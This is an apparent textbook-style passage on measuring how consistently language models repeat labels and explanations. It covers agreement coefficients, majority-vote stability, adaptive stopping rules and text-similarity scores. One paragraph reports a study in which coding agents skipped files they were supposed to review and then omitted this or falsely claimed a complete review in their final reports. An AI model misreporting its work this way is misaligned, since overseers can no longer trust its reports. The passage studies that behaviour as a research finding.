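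The two rates can differ widely. In a task that asked which edit of a band or film title was funny, with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o gave the same parsed answer in all ten runs on 95.2% of the questions, but the ten raw responses were not identical on any question. On college mathematics, the rates were 50% and 0%. Atil and colleagues caution that their parser relied on many hard-coded rules, so TARa@10 partly depends on the parser. A record with a fixed list of values largely removes that problem.

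In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) counted a multiple-choice question as consistent if at least nine of ten runs gave the same answer, a slightly looser rule than requiring all ten to agree. At a temperature of 0.3, three models with around 8 billion parameters met this standard on 53% to 79% of general-knowledge questions, and three models with 50 to 80 billion met it on 96% to 99%. For Llama-3-8B, the share dropped from 53% to 11% when the temperature rose to 1.0. Pinhanez and colleagues call this "0.99-consistency", but the name overstates how strict the standard is, because a question on which a model gives its usual answer only 80% of the time would still have a 38% chance of passing.

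### One dataset, several headline numbers

The effect of the choice of score is easiest to see on real data. In *Reliable Decision Support with LLMs*, Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 14 models read 1,350 news articles about listed companies and predict whether each article would raise or lower the company's share price the next day. Each model labelled every article five times at temperature 0.

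GPT-4o gave the same answer in all five runs for 92.3% of the articles. Four runs agreed on another 5.1%, and three on 2.5%. These figures imply a mean modal share of about 0.98 and a pairwise agreement of about 0.96, while the chance-corrected coefficients that Megahed and colleagues report are all 0.93. A team could therefore truthfully report anything from 92% to 98% for the same runs, depending on the measure it chose.

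Perfect agreement across runs ranged from 76.2% of examples for the smallest DeepSeek model to 98.4% for Google's gemma3:27B. Five of the fourteen models fell below the 90% to 98% range given in the abstract, one of them only slightly. Larger models were not reliably more consistent than smaller ones from the same provider. Most of the models were small or older, so these figures are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

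Some models also gave invalid answers such as "neutral", so Megahed and colleagues computed simple agreement twice, once excluding invalid answers and once with all five runs in the denominator. The second figure is more informative for someone who needs a usable value, although it does not distinguish invalid answers from disagreement between valid ones.

### Correcting for chance

Some agreement means very little. If a model answers "no" to nearly everything, its runs will agree on most items even if it scatters its few "yes" answers at random. Chance-corrected coefficients, such as the kappa used earlier for the astronomy judge, try to take this into account. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, give the form that many of them have in common:

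$$\frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

Here $A_o$ is the observed pairwise agreement and $A_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. $A_e$ is harder to determine because it cannot be observed. Each coefficient derives it from a different assumption about how the labels would fall if the runs had nothing in common.

Fleiss' kappa estimates chance agreement from the overall frequency of each label. If $p$ is the share of "yes" among all answers from all runs, then two unrelated answers agree with probability $A_e = p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Cohen's kappa, the best-known version, uses separate frequencies for each of two raters. Runs of one model are interchangeable, so pooling their answers makes more sense.

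Krippendorff's alpha is $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the expected disagreement. For complete data with unordered labels, it almost equals Fleiss' kappa, differing only by a small correction for sample size. It also handles missing values, which helps when some runs return no valid output, and it can be used with other definitions of disagreement.

Gwet's AC1 sets the chance term $A_e$ to $2p(1-p)$ for two labels. This is at most 0.5 and shrinks towards 0 as one label becomes dominant, while the chance term in kappa grows towards 1. The Brennan–Prediger coefficient sets $A_e$ to 0.5 for two labels.

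### The kappa paradox

For example, two runs might each fill in a yes-or-no field for 100 items. Both return "no" on 96 items. On the other four, one run returns "yes" and the other "no", so the runs never agree on a "yes".

The raw agreement is 0.96. Four of the 200 answers are "yes", so $p$ is 0.02, and the chance term in Fleiss' kappa is 0.0004 + 0.9604, or 0.9608. This is slightly more than the raw agreement, so kappa is negative. In AC1, the chance term is 0.0392, so AC1 is 0.96. The right-hand column shows the results when one item changes from "no" in both runs to "yes" in both.

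| | No "yes" repeated | One "yes" repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Fleiss' kappa | −0.02 | 0.31 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.02 | 0.32 |
| Brennan–Prediger | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Agreement on "yes" | 0 | 0.33 |
| Agreement on "no" | 0.98 | 0.98 |

*(Invented example.)*

Many researchers would say that kappa is misleading here, because the runs gave the same answer on 96 of 100 items and it seems absurd to describe this as no better than chance. A coefficient that jumps from −0.02 to 0.31 because of a single item is also not very useful. The same problem occurred with real judges in *Code as a Weapon* (2026), where five models sorted prompts into requests for code and requests for knowledge. In four collections, the consensus was "code" for all or almost all of the prompts, and the judges' average agreement ranged from 0.85 to 0.99, yet kappa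 was uninformative or even slightly negative. If all the items really belong to one category, kappa cannot show whether the judges could have told the two categories apart. When every answer is identical, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

But kappa reflects a real problem in the example, where no item received a "yes" in both runs. Two runs of a program that ignores the items and returns "yes" at random 2% of the time would be expected to agree on 96.08% of the items, which gives an AC1 of 0.96, the same as the model's. Menzner and Leidner point out that AC1 can be positive even when the labels are independent draws from a lopsided distribution. If "yes" means that a patient came to harm, anyone relying on the high AC1 would miss that the model's positive findings look like noise.

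Reporting agreement separately for each category resolves the conflict. For a value $v$, count how often a second run repeats it, given that one run returned it:

$$\frac{\sum_i n_{iv}(n_{iv}-1)}{\sum_i n_{iv}(n-1)}$$

where $n_{iv}$ is the number of runs that returned $v$ for item $i$. In the example this is 0 for "yes" and 192/196, or 0.98, for "no". Both readings were therefore right about a different label. The model's "no" is highly repeatable, and its "yes" has not been repeated once in four attempts. Four is a small number, but a reader can see that from the counts, whereas a kappa of −0.02 conceals it.

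The same calculation makes published coefficients easier to interpret, even when they compare different raters rather than repeated runs. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators graded answers and said "yes" to one of the questions in only 11.8% of cases. Fleiss' kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846. On a widely used scale for interpreting kappa, 0.411 would count as "moderate" agreement and 0.846 as "almost perfect", although both describe the same annotations. Together with the frequency of "yes", the kappa implies that raw agreement was about 88%, and that a second annotator repeated a "no" about 93% of the time and a "yes" about 48% of the time.

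Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results and reporting it with raw agreement and the frequency of each label. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also reports raw agreement alongside alpha and kappa, because one label often dominates in safety evaluation. For repeated runs of one model, raw pairwise agreement and agreement per category seem more useful than any single coefficient. The choice of coefficient made little difference in the news study by Megahed and colleagues, because the models called about half of the articles positive, and the chance-agreement terms are all 0.5 when two labels are equally common. The software could not compute Fleiss' kappa or AC1 for nine of the fourteen models, because each had at least one article for which all five answers were invalid.

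### Ordered scales

All the scores so far treat "moderate" against "severe" as exactly as bad as "mild" against "severe". On an ordered scale one can give partial credit for near misses. A common choice, used in *PrivDev* (2026), is the quadratic weight

$$w_{kl} = 1 - \left(\frac{s_k - s_l}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}\right)^2$$

where $s_k$ and $s_l$ are the positions of the two values on the scale. With "mild", "moderate" and "severe" at 1, 2 and 3, a pair one step apart gets a weight of 0.75 and a pair two steps apart gets 0. In the severity example, six pairs count fully and four count 0.75, which raises pairwise agreement from 0.6 to 0.9. Researchers can put the same weights into a chance-corrected coefficient. This turns kappa into quadratic weighted kappa, and AC1 into AC2.

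Weighted scores penalise a model only lightly for switching between neighbouring values. If two runs each chose "moderate" or "severe" at random with equal probability, their weighted agreement would average 0.875 before any correction for chance. Such switching may be acceptable for a trend chart, but not if "severe" triggers an investigation. The weights also assume equal distances between the steps and, like the median, cannot handle "Cannot determine", which has no position on the scale. It is best to report exact agreement as well.

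### Sets of labels

When a field can hold several labels, two runs may agree on some and not on others. Hamming agreement is the fraction of matching answers when every possible label is treated as a separate yes-or-no question. It counts labels that both runs left out as matches, and there are many of these when the list of possible labels is long.

Menzner and Leidner give an example in which annotators marked sentences from news articles with any of 31 types of bias. For one sentence, one annotator chose two types and another chose three different ones. Although they shared no labels, their Hamming agreement was 26/31, or 0.84, because they agreed that the other 26 types were absent. Adding irrelevant types to the list would have raised their agreement further.

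The Jaccard index avoids this by dividing the number of labels both annotators chose by the number chosen by at least one of them. It is 0 for that pair. A third annotator chose two of the second annotator's three types, so those two annotators have a Jaccard index of 0.67 and a Hamming agreement of 0.97. A related measure, MASI, multiplies the Jaccard index by a factor that lowers the score less if one set contains the other than if they only overlap.

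Joint omissions can be informative, provided the rater actually considered each label. Menzner and Leidner mention aircraft engineers who work through a checklist of possible defects, where an empty box is itself a finding. Even then, a combined coefficient can obscure rare labels. With Hamming agreement and the chance model of Fleiss' kappa, each label's weight in the total is proportional to $2p(1-p)$, so a label that appears 2% of the time counts about a thirteenth as much as one that appears half the time.

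### Nested records

If a record has a fixed set of fields, a program can simply score each field separately. This is harder if fields contain lists or other records. Suppose one run lists two victims in an incident form, and another lists the same two in reverse order and adds a third. Comparing the lists by position would show every entry as changed.

One method treats each record as a tree, with the form as the root, its fields as branches and the values as leaves. The tree edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and relabellings that turns one tree into the other. Dividing this distance by the size of the trees makes large and small records comparable. *Structure-BiEval* (2026) illustrates why structure matters with an example in which a model attaches an address to the top level of a record instead of to the user it belongs to. Every field name and value is correct,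 but the misplaced address changes the record's meaning.

Ordinary tree edit distance is sensitive to order and counts any change of wording as a complete mismatch. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *STED and Consistency Scoring*, developed Semantic Tree Edit Distance to compare repeated JSON outputs. At each level, it pairs the branches of the two trees to give the smallest total difference, regardless of their order. It compares the leaves using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so two phrasings of the same content add little to the distance. A second step combines the scores from many repeated outputs into one consistency score.

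On synthetic records, STED scored the similarity of versions with the same meaning at 0.86 to 0.90 and versions with a broken structure at 0.0. Wang, Yu and colleagues compared six models and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept an almost perfect structure even at a temperature of 0.9, while Claude 3 Haiku and Amazon's Nova Pro became much less consistent.

*Object Aligner* (2026), which presents a competing measure, notes that STED ignores order throughout and has only a few global weights, with no settings for individual fields. STED would therefore miss a change in the order of events in an incident, and it cannot make a changed severity label count for more than a reworded remark. Embeddings are also a poor fit for values from a fixed list, because "moderate" and "severe" have fairly similar meanings but lead to different decisions. For a form like the one in the example, it seems better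 to compare the labels exactly, field by field, and to use a tree measure only for the nested parts.

### Measurements on records and verdicts

Several studies from 2026 measured value consistency on tasks like those in this field. The closest to the severity example is a pilot by the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), eight models each classified 10 incidents three times under five schemes, including the severity of harm and the type of risk. Averaged over the schemes, consistency ranged from 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Claude Opus 4.6.

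MIT describes the measure as how often a model produces the same rating in three runs. This most naturally means how often all three runs agree, but it could also mean the share of pairs of runs that agree. In that case, a model could score 69% with all three runs agreeing on as few as 54% of the ratings. The measure is unlikely to be the average share of runs that gave the most common rating, since even a model that split two to one on every rating would score 67%. The sample is also tiny. Three of the schemes have one rating per incident, so a single incident moves their scores by ten percentage points. The gap between the best and worst model is probably real, but small differences between models mean little in this pilot. Haiku 4.5 was the least consistent model, yet it was among the three that agreed best with the human consensus on severity.

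Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) used a much larger sample and more runs in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They studied coding agents that had not opened all the files they were supposed to review. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, classified each agent's final report as admitting the gap, leaving it out or falsely claiming a complete review. To test the judge, they gave it the same input eight times for each of 774 agent runs.

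All eight verdicts matched in 705 cases, or 91.1%, and the mean modal share was 0.977. These figures imply a mean modal share of about 0.74 in the other 69 cases, or roughly six verdicts against two. In 43 of the 69, the verdicts were split between an omission and a false claim. Smyth and colleagues count both as misleading, so these splits don't affect their main result. When they repeatedly drew one of the eight verdicts for each case, the share of misleading reports stayed between 80.5% and 81.7% in 95% of the draws. The 80.4% in their main analysis is just below this range, but the difference is too small to affect their conclusion. The judge is therefore consistent enough for a total over 774 cases, but it would still be wise to check all eight verdicts before accusing a particular agent of a false claim.

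Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, tested six inexpensive language models as judges of emotional-support conversations in Korean. The models had to decide whether a helper had met or violated a rule, or whether the rule did not apply. Each model judged 36 constructed cases three times at its default temperature, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest level. Han and Kim also rewrote rules without changing their meaning, for example as double negatives, and counted how often a model's verdict changed.

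| Model | Fleiss' kappa, three runs | Verdict changed after rewording (Korean rules) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.97 | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.95 | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.94 | 11.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.90 | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.86 | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.74 | 24.3% |

The models that gave the most consistent verdicts on identical requests were mostly also the least sensitive to wording. Part of this link is automatic, because a model that changes its verdict between identical requests will also change it between reworded ones. Claude wrote all the test material, and Han and Kim acknowledge that this may have helped the Claude judges. They conclude that run-to-run variation explains some, but not most, of the disagreement between models.

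Few studies measure how consistently a person repeats their own labels, so such figures are hard to compare with human consistency. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment with one of seven plot functions, such as "exchange" or "disruption". The expert did this three times for each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Kappa for the expert's labels was between 0.17 and 0.29, although the expert had invented the scheme. For repeated runs of three model families, it was between 0.50 and 0.85. The models' runs were nearly simultaneous, however, so Shvets compares the levels only loosely. A person who repeated the task after an hour would remember their earlier answers, while a model in a fresh session would not, so there may be no interval that makes the comparison fair.

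## How many runs does a stable vote need?

Modal share and pairwise agreement describe how much the runs within one vote agree. A team that publishes the winning label also needs to know how likely a repeat of the whole vote, with new runs, is to return the same label. Only that probability measures the published label's stability, and it can differ greatly from the agreement among the runs. If a model returns "moderate" in 60% of runs and "severe" in 40%, a vote of 1,001 runs would return "moderate" almost every time, although about 400 of those runs would return "severe".

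### The calculation for two labels

Let $p$ be the probability that a single run returns the model's favoured label, and assume that the runs are independent and that all the others return one alternative. With an odd number of runs $n$, the favoured label wins if more than half of the runs return it. The binomial distribution gives the probability of this:

$$Q_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

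Two separate votes agree if both return the favoured label or both return the alternative, so the stability of the vote is

$$S_n = Q_n^2 + (1-Q_n)^2$$

For $p = 0.8$ and five runs, the favoured label wins 5–0 with probability 0.328, 4–1 with probability 0.410 and 3–2 with probability 0.205, so it wins the vote with probability 0.942. Two five-run votes therefore agree with probability $0.942^2 + 0.058^2 \approx 0.89$, compared with 0.68 for two single runs. The table gives the probability that two votes agree in other cases.

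| Runs per vote | $p$ = 0.9 | $p$ = 0.8 | $p$ = 0.7 | $p$ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| 9 | >0.99 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| 25 | >0.99 | >0.99 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

Majority voting helps least on borderline items, even though their changing labels are the reason for voting. Going from one run to five removes about nine tenths of the disagreement between repeated votes when the model returns its favoured label 90% of the time, two thirds at 80%, and only a tenth at 60%. For two votes to agree 95% of the time, each needs nine runs at 80% but more than 90 runs at 60%. If both labels are equally likely, no number of runs helps.

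### More than two labels

With three or more labels, how often the favoured label wins depends on how the other runs are divided as well as on its own share. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) give an example in *Which Answers Agree?*. Eight of 20 stored runs return the same answer, and a vote draws nine of the 20 at random. That answer wins 20.5% of the time if the other twelve runs all agree with each other, and 97.8% of the time if they all differ from each other.

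*Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) gives the general formula for a known distribution, which adds up the multinomial probabilities of every split in which the favoured label does not get more votes than every other label. In practice the distribution is unknown, but a team that has kept its runs can estimate the result from the counts. Gui and Chen's group developed an exact method that averages over every vote of a given size from a stored pool, without new runs or simulated random draws. They used it to measure accuracy, but it also works for stability.

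Suppose that 12 of 20 stored runs returned "moderate" and eight returned "severe". "Moderate" wins 70% of all possible five-run votes. An estimate of how often two votes agree must use votes with no runs in common, because shared runs would make them agree more often than two fresh votes would. Across all ways of drawing two separate groups of five from this pool, the votes agree only 50% of the time. A team could therefore publish "moderate" based on one such vote, even though its stored runs suggest that a repeat is as likely as not to give another label.

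### What a few identical runs prove

The calculations above start from a known $p$, but a team usually has only a handful of runs from which to infer it. Let $q$ be the probability that a run returns anything other than a particular label. The chance that $n$ runs in a row all return the label is $(1-q)^n$. If this chance is below 5%, the identical runs exclude that value of $q$ at the one-sided 95% level. The largest value they cannot exclude is

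$$q_{\max} = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

with $\alpha = 0.05$. For five runs this is 45%. Five identical answers in a row are therefore compatible with a model that changes its answer in more than four runs out of ten. Ten identical runs lower the limit to 26%, and 20 lower it to 14%. It takes 59 to bring it below 5%.

Even the 45% figure assumes that somebody chose the label before looking at the runs, for example because an earlier vote had returned it. If the label is whichever one came up five times, the evidence is weaker. Two equally likely labels produce five identical runs one time in 16, or 6.25%, so ruling out a coin toss at the 95% level takes six identical runs rather than five.

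A split vote is even weaker evidence. In the severity example, "moderate" won by four votes to one, a modal share of 0.8. If "moderate" is treated as a label chosen in advance, this result rules out only a true share below about 34%, so it does not establish that "moderate" is the label the model returns most often.

These limits apply to a single item. A dataset can provide much better evidence about the average item, because every item contributes. If two runs agree on all of 200 randomly chosen items, the average rate of disagreement is probably below 1.5%. But this is little evidence about any particular item, and repeated runs may still split almost evenly on a few of them.

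### What combining a few runs achieved

Wang and Wang (2025), in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, measured the effect of voting on real data. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on five kinds of finance and accounting task: classification, sentiment analysis, summarisation, text generation and prediction. They ran each task 50 times over 50 days, though not every model did every task. On a yes-or-no question, whether a sentence from a company report was forward-looking, the two cheaper models each gave the same answer in all 50 runs for more than 92% of sentences.

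They tested voting on a harder task, in which the same two models placed sentences from US Federal Reserve statements on a five-step scale from "dovish" to "hawkish". They kept only sentences on which the 50 runs had disagreed. For each sentence, they drew a few runs at random, took the majority label, and repeated this until they had 50 votes. They counted the sentences on which all 50 votes agreed.

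| Sentences with 50 identical votes | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the curve | about 25% | near 0% |
| Five runs per vote | 65% | 55% |
| Twenty runs per vote | nearly 85% | about 78% |

Wang and Wang conclude that three to five runs capture much of the benefit at a modest cost. This is true on average, but after five runs, between a third and a half of these sentences still failed the strict test of 50 identical votes, and some failed even after 20. The binomial calculation predicts this pattern of quick gains on the easier sentences and slow progress on near-ties.

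The figures for larger votes are probably too favourable, because all the votes came from the same 50 runs. Two votes of 20 runs drawn from this pool share eight runs on average, while two votes of five share half a run, so the overlap matters much less for votes of five.

For numbers, Wang and Wang averaged the runs instead of voting. Summary lengths for the same document typically differed by 8.5% between single runs and by about 3% between averages of five runs. Averaging helps a researcher who uses length as a variable, although it doesn't produce a summary. In their simulated regressions with such a variable, 97.35% of conclusions about statistical significance were correct with one run per document and 98.49% with three. A study that needs only an overall relationship may therefore gain little from extra runs.

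More stable labels were not always better. On financial news sentences where the runs had disagreed, voting raised GPT-4o-mini's F1 score from about 0.75 to 0.84 but lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's from about 0.28 to below 0.23.

### Stopping once the runs agree

A fixed number of runs wastes money on easy items and is too small for hard ones. With a stopping rule, the vote counts so far instead determine whether to make more runs.

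Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, introduced a simple rule called Adaptive-Consistency. After each run it takes the votes for the leader, $v_1$, and for the runner-up, $v_2$, and ignores any other labels. Before the first run, it treats every possible division between the two as equally likely. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the resulting probability that the leader is truly ahead:

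$$P\left(p_1 > \tfrac12\right) = \frac{1}{B(v_1+1,\,v_2+1)}\int_{1/2}^{1} t^{v_1}(1-t)^{v_2}\,dt$$

Here $p_1$ is the leader's true share of the runs that return one of the two labels, and $B$ is the beta function, which makes the total probability 1. The rule stops when the result exceeds 0.95. Three identical runs give 0.94 and four give 0.97, so it can stop after four. In the severity example, the first four runs returned "moderate", so the rule would have stopped before run 5 returned "severe". If the "severe" run had come earlier, the count of 4–1 would have given 0.89, and the rule would have continued until the count reached 6–1.

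Adaptive-Consistency needed on average 3.3 times fewer runs than a fixed number, which was 40 on most tasks, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1%. It was tested on 17 reasoning and coding datasets with three models that are now old. However, the 0.95 confidence threshold does not limit the rate of wrong decisions, because the rule checks after every run and so has several opportunities to stop on a lead that arose by chance. If two labels are equally likely, the first four runs are identical one time in eight, and the rule then stops with 97% confidence in a label that another run would return only half the time.

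Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Escape Sky-High Cost*, check the answers less often. Their method makes runs in windows of five or eight and stops when all the answers in a window agree. If no window is unanimous by the maximum of 40 or 64 runs, it takes a vote over all of them. With GPT-4, this saved 80.1% of the runs on GSM8K, the school-level word problems, but only 33.8% on MATH, a harder set. Accuracy on both was the same as with the full number of runs.

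Li and colleagues use a normal approximation to calculate that a window of eight runs has at most a 0.2% chance of unanimously returning a label other than the model's most frequent one. The approximation is poor for so few runs. A label that the model returns half the time has a 1/256 (0.4%) chance of filling a window of eight and a 3.1% chance of filling a window of five. The chance of a wrong stop also accumulates, because a hard item goes through several windows. If two labels have shares of 60% and 40%, about 12% of early stops with windows of five return the less frequent label. A full vote of 40 runs would return that label about 10% of the time, so stopping early adds little error here, but the item is unstable under either procedure.

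### Stopping with a guarantee

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's Martingale Majority Certificate limits the error even though it checks after every run. It keeps two scores that start at 1. One rises when a new run returns the current leader and falls when it returns the runner-up. The other does the same for the leader against all the remaining labels combined. If the leader were not truly ahead in one of these comparisons, that score would behave like a gambler's money in a game that is at best fair, and would have at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how many runs were made. If the permitted error is 5%, the rule therefore stops once both scores reach 20.

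The rule is guaranteed to stop with a label other than the model's most frequent one at most 5% of the time, provided that the runs are independent draws from one unchanging distribution and that a single label is the most frequent. With one of the default settings, it needs at least seven runs that match the leading label, compared with four for Adaptive-Consistency. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 problems from MATH, with a permitted error of 10%, the rule used 74.9 of 100 available runs on average, and the accuracy of the vote did not change. When only ten runs were available, it used 9.7 of them, so it saves almost no runs when few are available.

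A cleverer rule could not do much better on near-ties. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Self-Consistency*, give the minimum average number of runs that any rule with such a guarantee needs if it sees only the labels. For a permitted error $\delta$ it is approximately

$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p_1 \ln\frac{2p_1}{p_1+p_2} + p_2 \ln\frac{2p_2}{p_1+p_2}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are now the shares of the two most frequent labels among all runs. The formula is exact only in the limit of very small errors, so the results at 5% are rough: about 16 runs for shares of 80% and 20%, and about 149 for 60% and 40%. When the gap between the two shares is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number of runs.

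One way around this limit is to use the probabilities that some models provide for each permitted value at the end of a run, which are more informative than the returned value alone. Huang and colleagues' own rule uses these probabilities and needed 46.4% to 95.6% fewer runs than rules that use only the answers. They tested it on multiple-choice questions with small open-weight models. Filling in a form with a short list of values is a similar task, if the interface provides the probabilities.

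### Most frequent or more than half?

A certificate can show either that a label is the most frequent or that it has an absolute majority, meaning more than half of all runs. Being the most frequent is enough for a stable plurality vote. For example, a label with 45% of runs, against 30% and 25% for two others, will win almost every large vote, but a valid test for an absolute majority should almost never certify it, however many runs there are. An absolute majority matters mainly for keeping the fields of a record consistent with each other.

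The Martingale Majority Certificate requires less than an absolute majority, although Huang and colleagues describe it as certifying one. The leader must beat the runner-up and also beat all the remaining labels combined. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan call a test for an absolute majority "unnecessarily strong". In the example above, 45% beats both 30% and 25%, so the certificate can succeed. With shares of 35%, 25%, 20% and 20%, it would normally fail, because the last two labels add up to 40%. In a field with only three permitted values, the second condition excludes nothing, because only one label remains after the leader and the runner-up.

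*CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, May 2026) removed the extra condition. Its rule tests whether a label named in advance is the single most frequent one. The rule requires strong evidence that the label is ahead of both its closest rival and any label that has not yet appeared. The chance of wrongly certifying a label stays below the chosen limit, again assuming independent runs from one distribution. The user does not need to know the full list of possible answers.

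This helps most when answers are scattered. In a simulation meant to resemble language-model answers, CITE certified the most frequent label in 93% of trials with a limit of 512 runs, using 234 runs on average. The martingale certificate succeeded in at most 0.2% of trials, even with 2,048 runs. On ER-REASON, a benchmark of emergency-room decisions, answers from the open-weight model Qwen3-30B were concentrated, and CITE certified at least 98% of them after about 12 runs on average. The two methods' certification rates differed by at most 5.4 percentage points across all run limits and both models tested on that benchmark. The choice between the methods should therefore matter little for a severity field with three values.

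The label must be named in advance, which suits an audit, where a team makes fresh runs to test a label it has already published. For a new item, the team has to pick a candidate label from initial runs and exclude those runs from the test. Ota and colleagues have not yet extended the guarantee to a rule that follows whichever label is currently ahead.

No certificate covers a change in the model itself, such as the overnight label changes that Suzuki found, because it is based on runs from a distribution that may have changed by the next day.

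### Declining to answer

Near-ties can use up any reasonable budget, so a rule also needs the option of giving no answer. *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a rule. The user sets a maximum number of runs and a permitted error. The rule then either stops early with an answer, uses the remaining runs for a vote, or gives no answer because it cannot show that the budget is large enough.

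In its certified mode, BARS has a proven limit on the probability that it returns an answer other than the model's most frequent one. This mode assumes independent runs, a single most frequent label and a known maximum number of labels. In an example with up to ten labels, the rule cannot stop early before roughly 200 runs if the top two shares are 80 percentage points apart, 2,000 if they are 40 points apart, and 22,000 if they are 20 points apart. It needs so many runs partly because it has to show that the gap exceeds ten points, which is harder than showing which label leads.

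The practical mode replaces the proved limit with a rule of thumb tuned on test cases. In a small trial with Qwen2.5-7B and 80 questions per dataset, it used 22.3% fewer runs on GSM8K than always running eight, but it gave no answer for 18.8% of the questions. On MATH it gave no answer for about half. The savings are modest, and Liu and colleagues state that this mode has no guarantee. A missing answer is still useful in a system that fills in forms, because it identifies reports on which another vote might well return a different label, and a person can then read them.

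## How is the wording of two explanations compared?

Majority voting works on labels because several runs usually return exactly the same one, but explanations rarely repeat word for word. In the severity example, the four runs that returned "moderate" gave four different sentences, so a vote among them would end in a tie. A vote among all five runs would pick the sentence that runs 1 and 5 share, even though they used it to support different labels.

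Researchers score how alike two explanations are, usually from 0 to 1, and average the scores over pairs of runs. The simplest scores measure surface similarity by counting shared words or characters, regardless of meaning. A program can compute them for thousands of pairs in seconds, and the same two texts always get the same score. These scores also don't require a second model, which could make its own mistakes or change with the next release.

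### Exact match and shared words

Before comparing two texts, a program normally converts them to lower case, removes the punctuation and splits them into words. Exact match is 1 if the results are identical and 0 otherwise. In the example, it is 1 for one of the ten pairs. Two texts that score 0 may differ only in an article such as "the", or they may contradict each other.

The Jaccard index, introduced earlier for sets of labels, also works on sets of words. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of different words in the two explanations, it is

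$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Explanation 1 contains nine different words. Explanation 3 contains the same nine plus "no", so the two share nine of ten different words and score 0.90. Explanations 1 and 2 contain 19 different words between them and share only "the", so they score 0.05.

Jaccard ignores word order, so "The chatbot advised the patient" and "The patient advised the chatbot" have a score of 1. *Threading the Needle* (2025), which compares explanations for differing human labels, applies the same formula to sequences of $n$ neighbouring words (n-grams), for $n$ from 1 to 3. Longer sequences make the score more sensitive to word order and insertions. For explanations 1 and 3, the score falls from 0.90 with single words to 0.73 with pairs and 0.55 with triples.

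### Measures that depend on order

The Levenshtein distance $d$ is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer text, $\max(m,n)$, gives a similarity:

$$1 - \frac{d}{\max(m,n)}$$

Edits can be counted in words or characters. Explanation 3 differs from explanation 1 by one inserted word out of 11, which gives a similarity of 0.91, or by three inserted characters out of 70, which gives 0.96. Researchers who report a Levenshtein similarity should say which unit they used.

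ROUGE-L, which comes from the evaluation of automatic summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. If this sequence has $L$ words and the texts have $m$ and $n$, the usual balanced form of the score is

$$\frac{2L}{m+n}$$

All ten words of explanation 1 occur in the same order in explanation 3, which has eleven words, so their ROUGE-L score is 20/21, or 0.95. Rearranging the words lowers the score sharply. "After the chatbot advised waiting, the patient needed hospital care" has the same words and meaning as explanation 1, but the two score only 0.50.

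SequenceMatcher is a tool in *difflib*, a module of Python's standard library. According to the *difflib* documentation, it looks for the longest unbroken block that two sequences share, then repeats the search on the parts to the left and right of that block. The score is $2M/T$, where $M$ is the number of matched elements and $T$ is the total number of elements in both sequences. For ordinary text, the elements are characters.

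The formula resembles that of ROUGE-L, but the method fixes one matching block at a time and can miss better combinations. "Tide" compared with "diet" scores 0.25, while "diet" compared with "tide" scores 0.5. In the first case, the "t" that begins "tide" is matched with the "t" that ends "diet", which leaves nothing further to match. A default setting can also distort scores for longer texts. If a sequence has at least 200 elements, SequenceMatcher treats any element whose repeats make up more than 1% of the sequence as junk. When English text is compared by characters, this affects most of the alphabet. For long explanations, it is better to compare words or turn the setting off.

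### BLEU

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, proposed a score for machine translation that compares a candidate text with one or more reference translations. For each $n$ from 1 to 4, $p_n$ is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference. The program counts a repeated n-gram at most as often as it occurs in any single reference. Otherwise "the the the the the the the" would score perfectly against "The cat is on the mat"; with the limit, $p_1$ is 2/7. The score is

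$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\, e^{1-r/c}\right)\cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $c$ is the length of the candidate and $r$ that of the reference. The first factor lowers the score of candidates that are too short.

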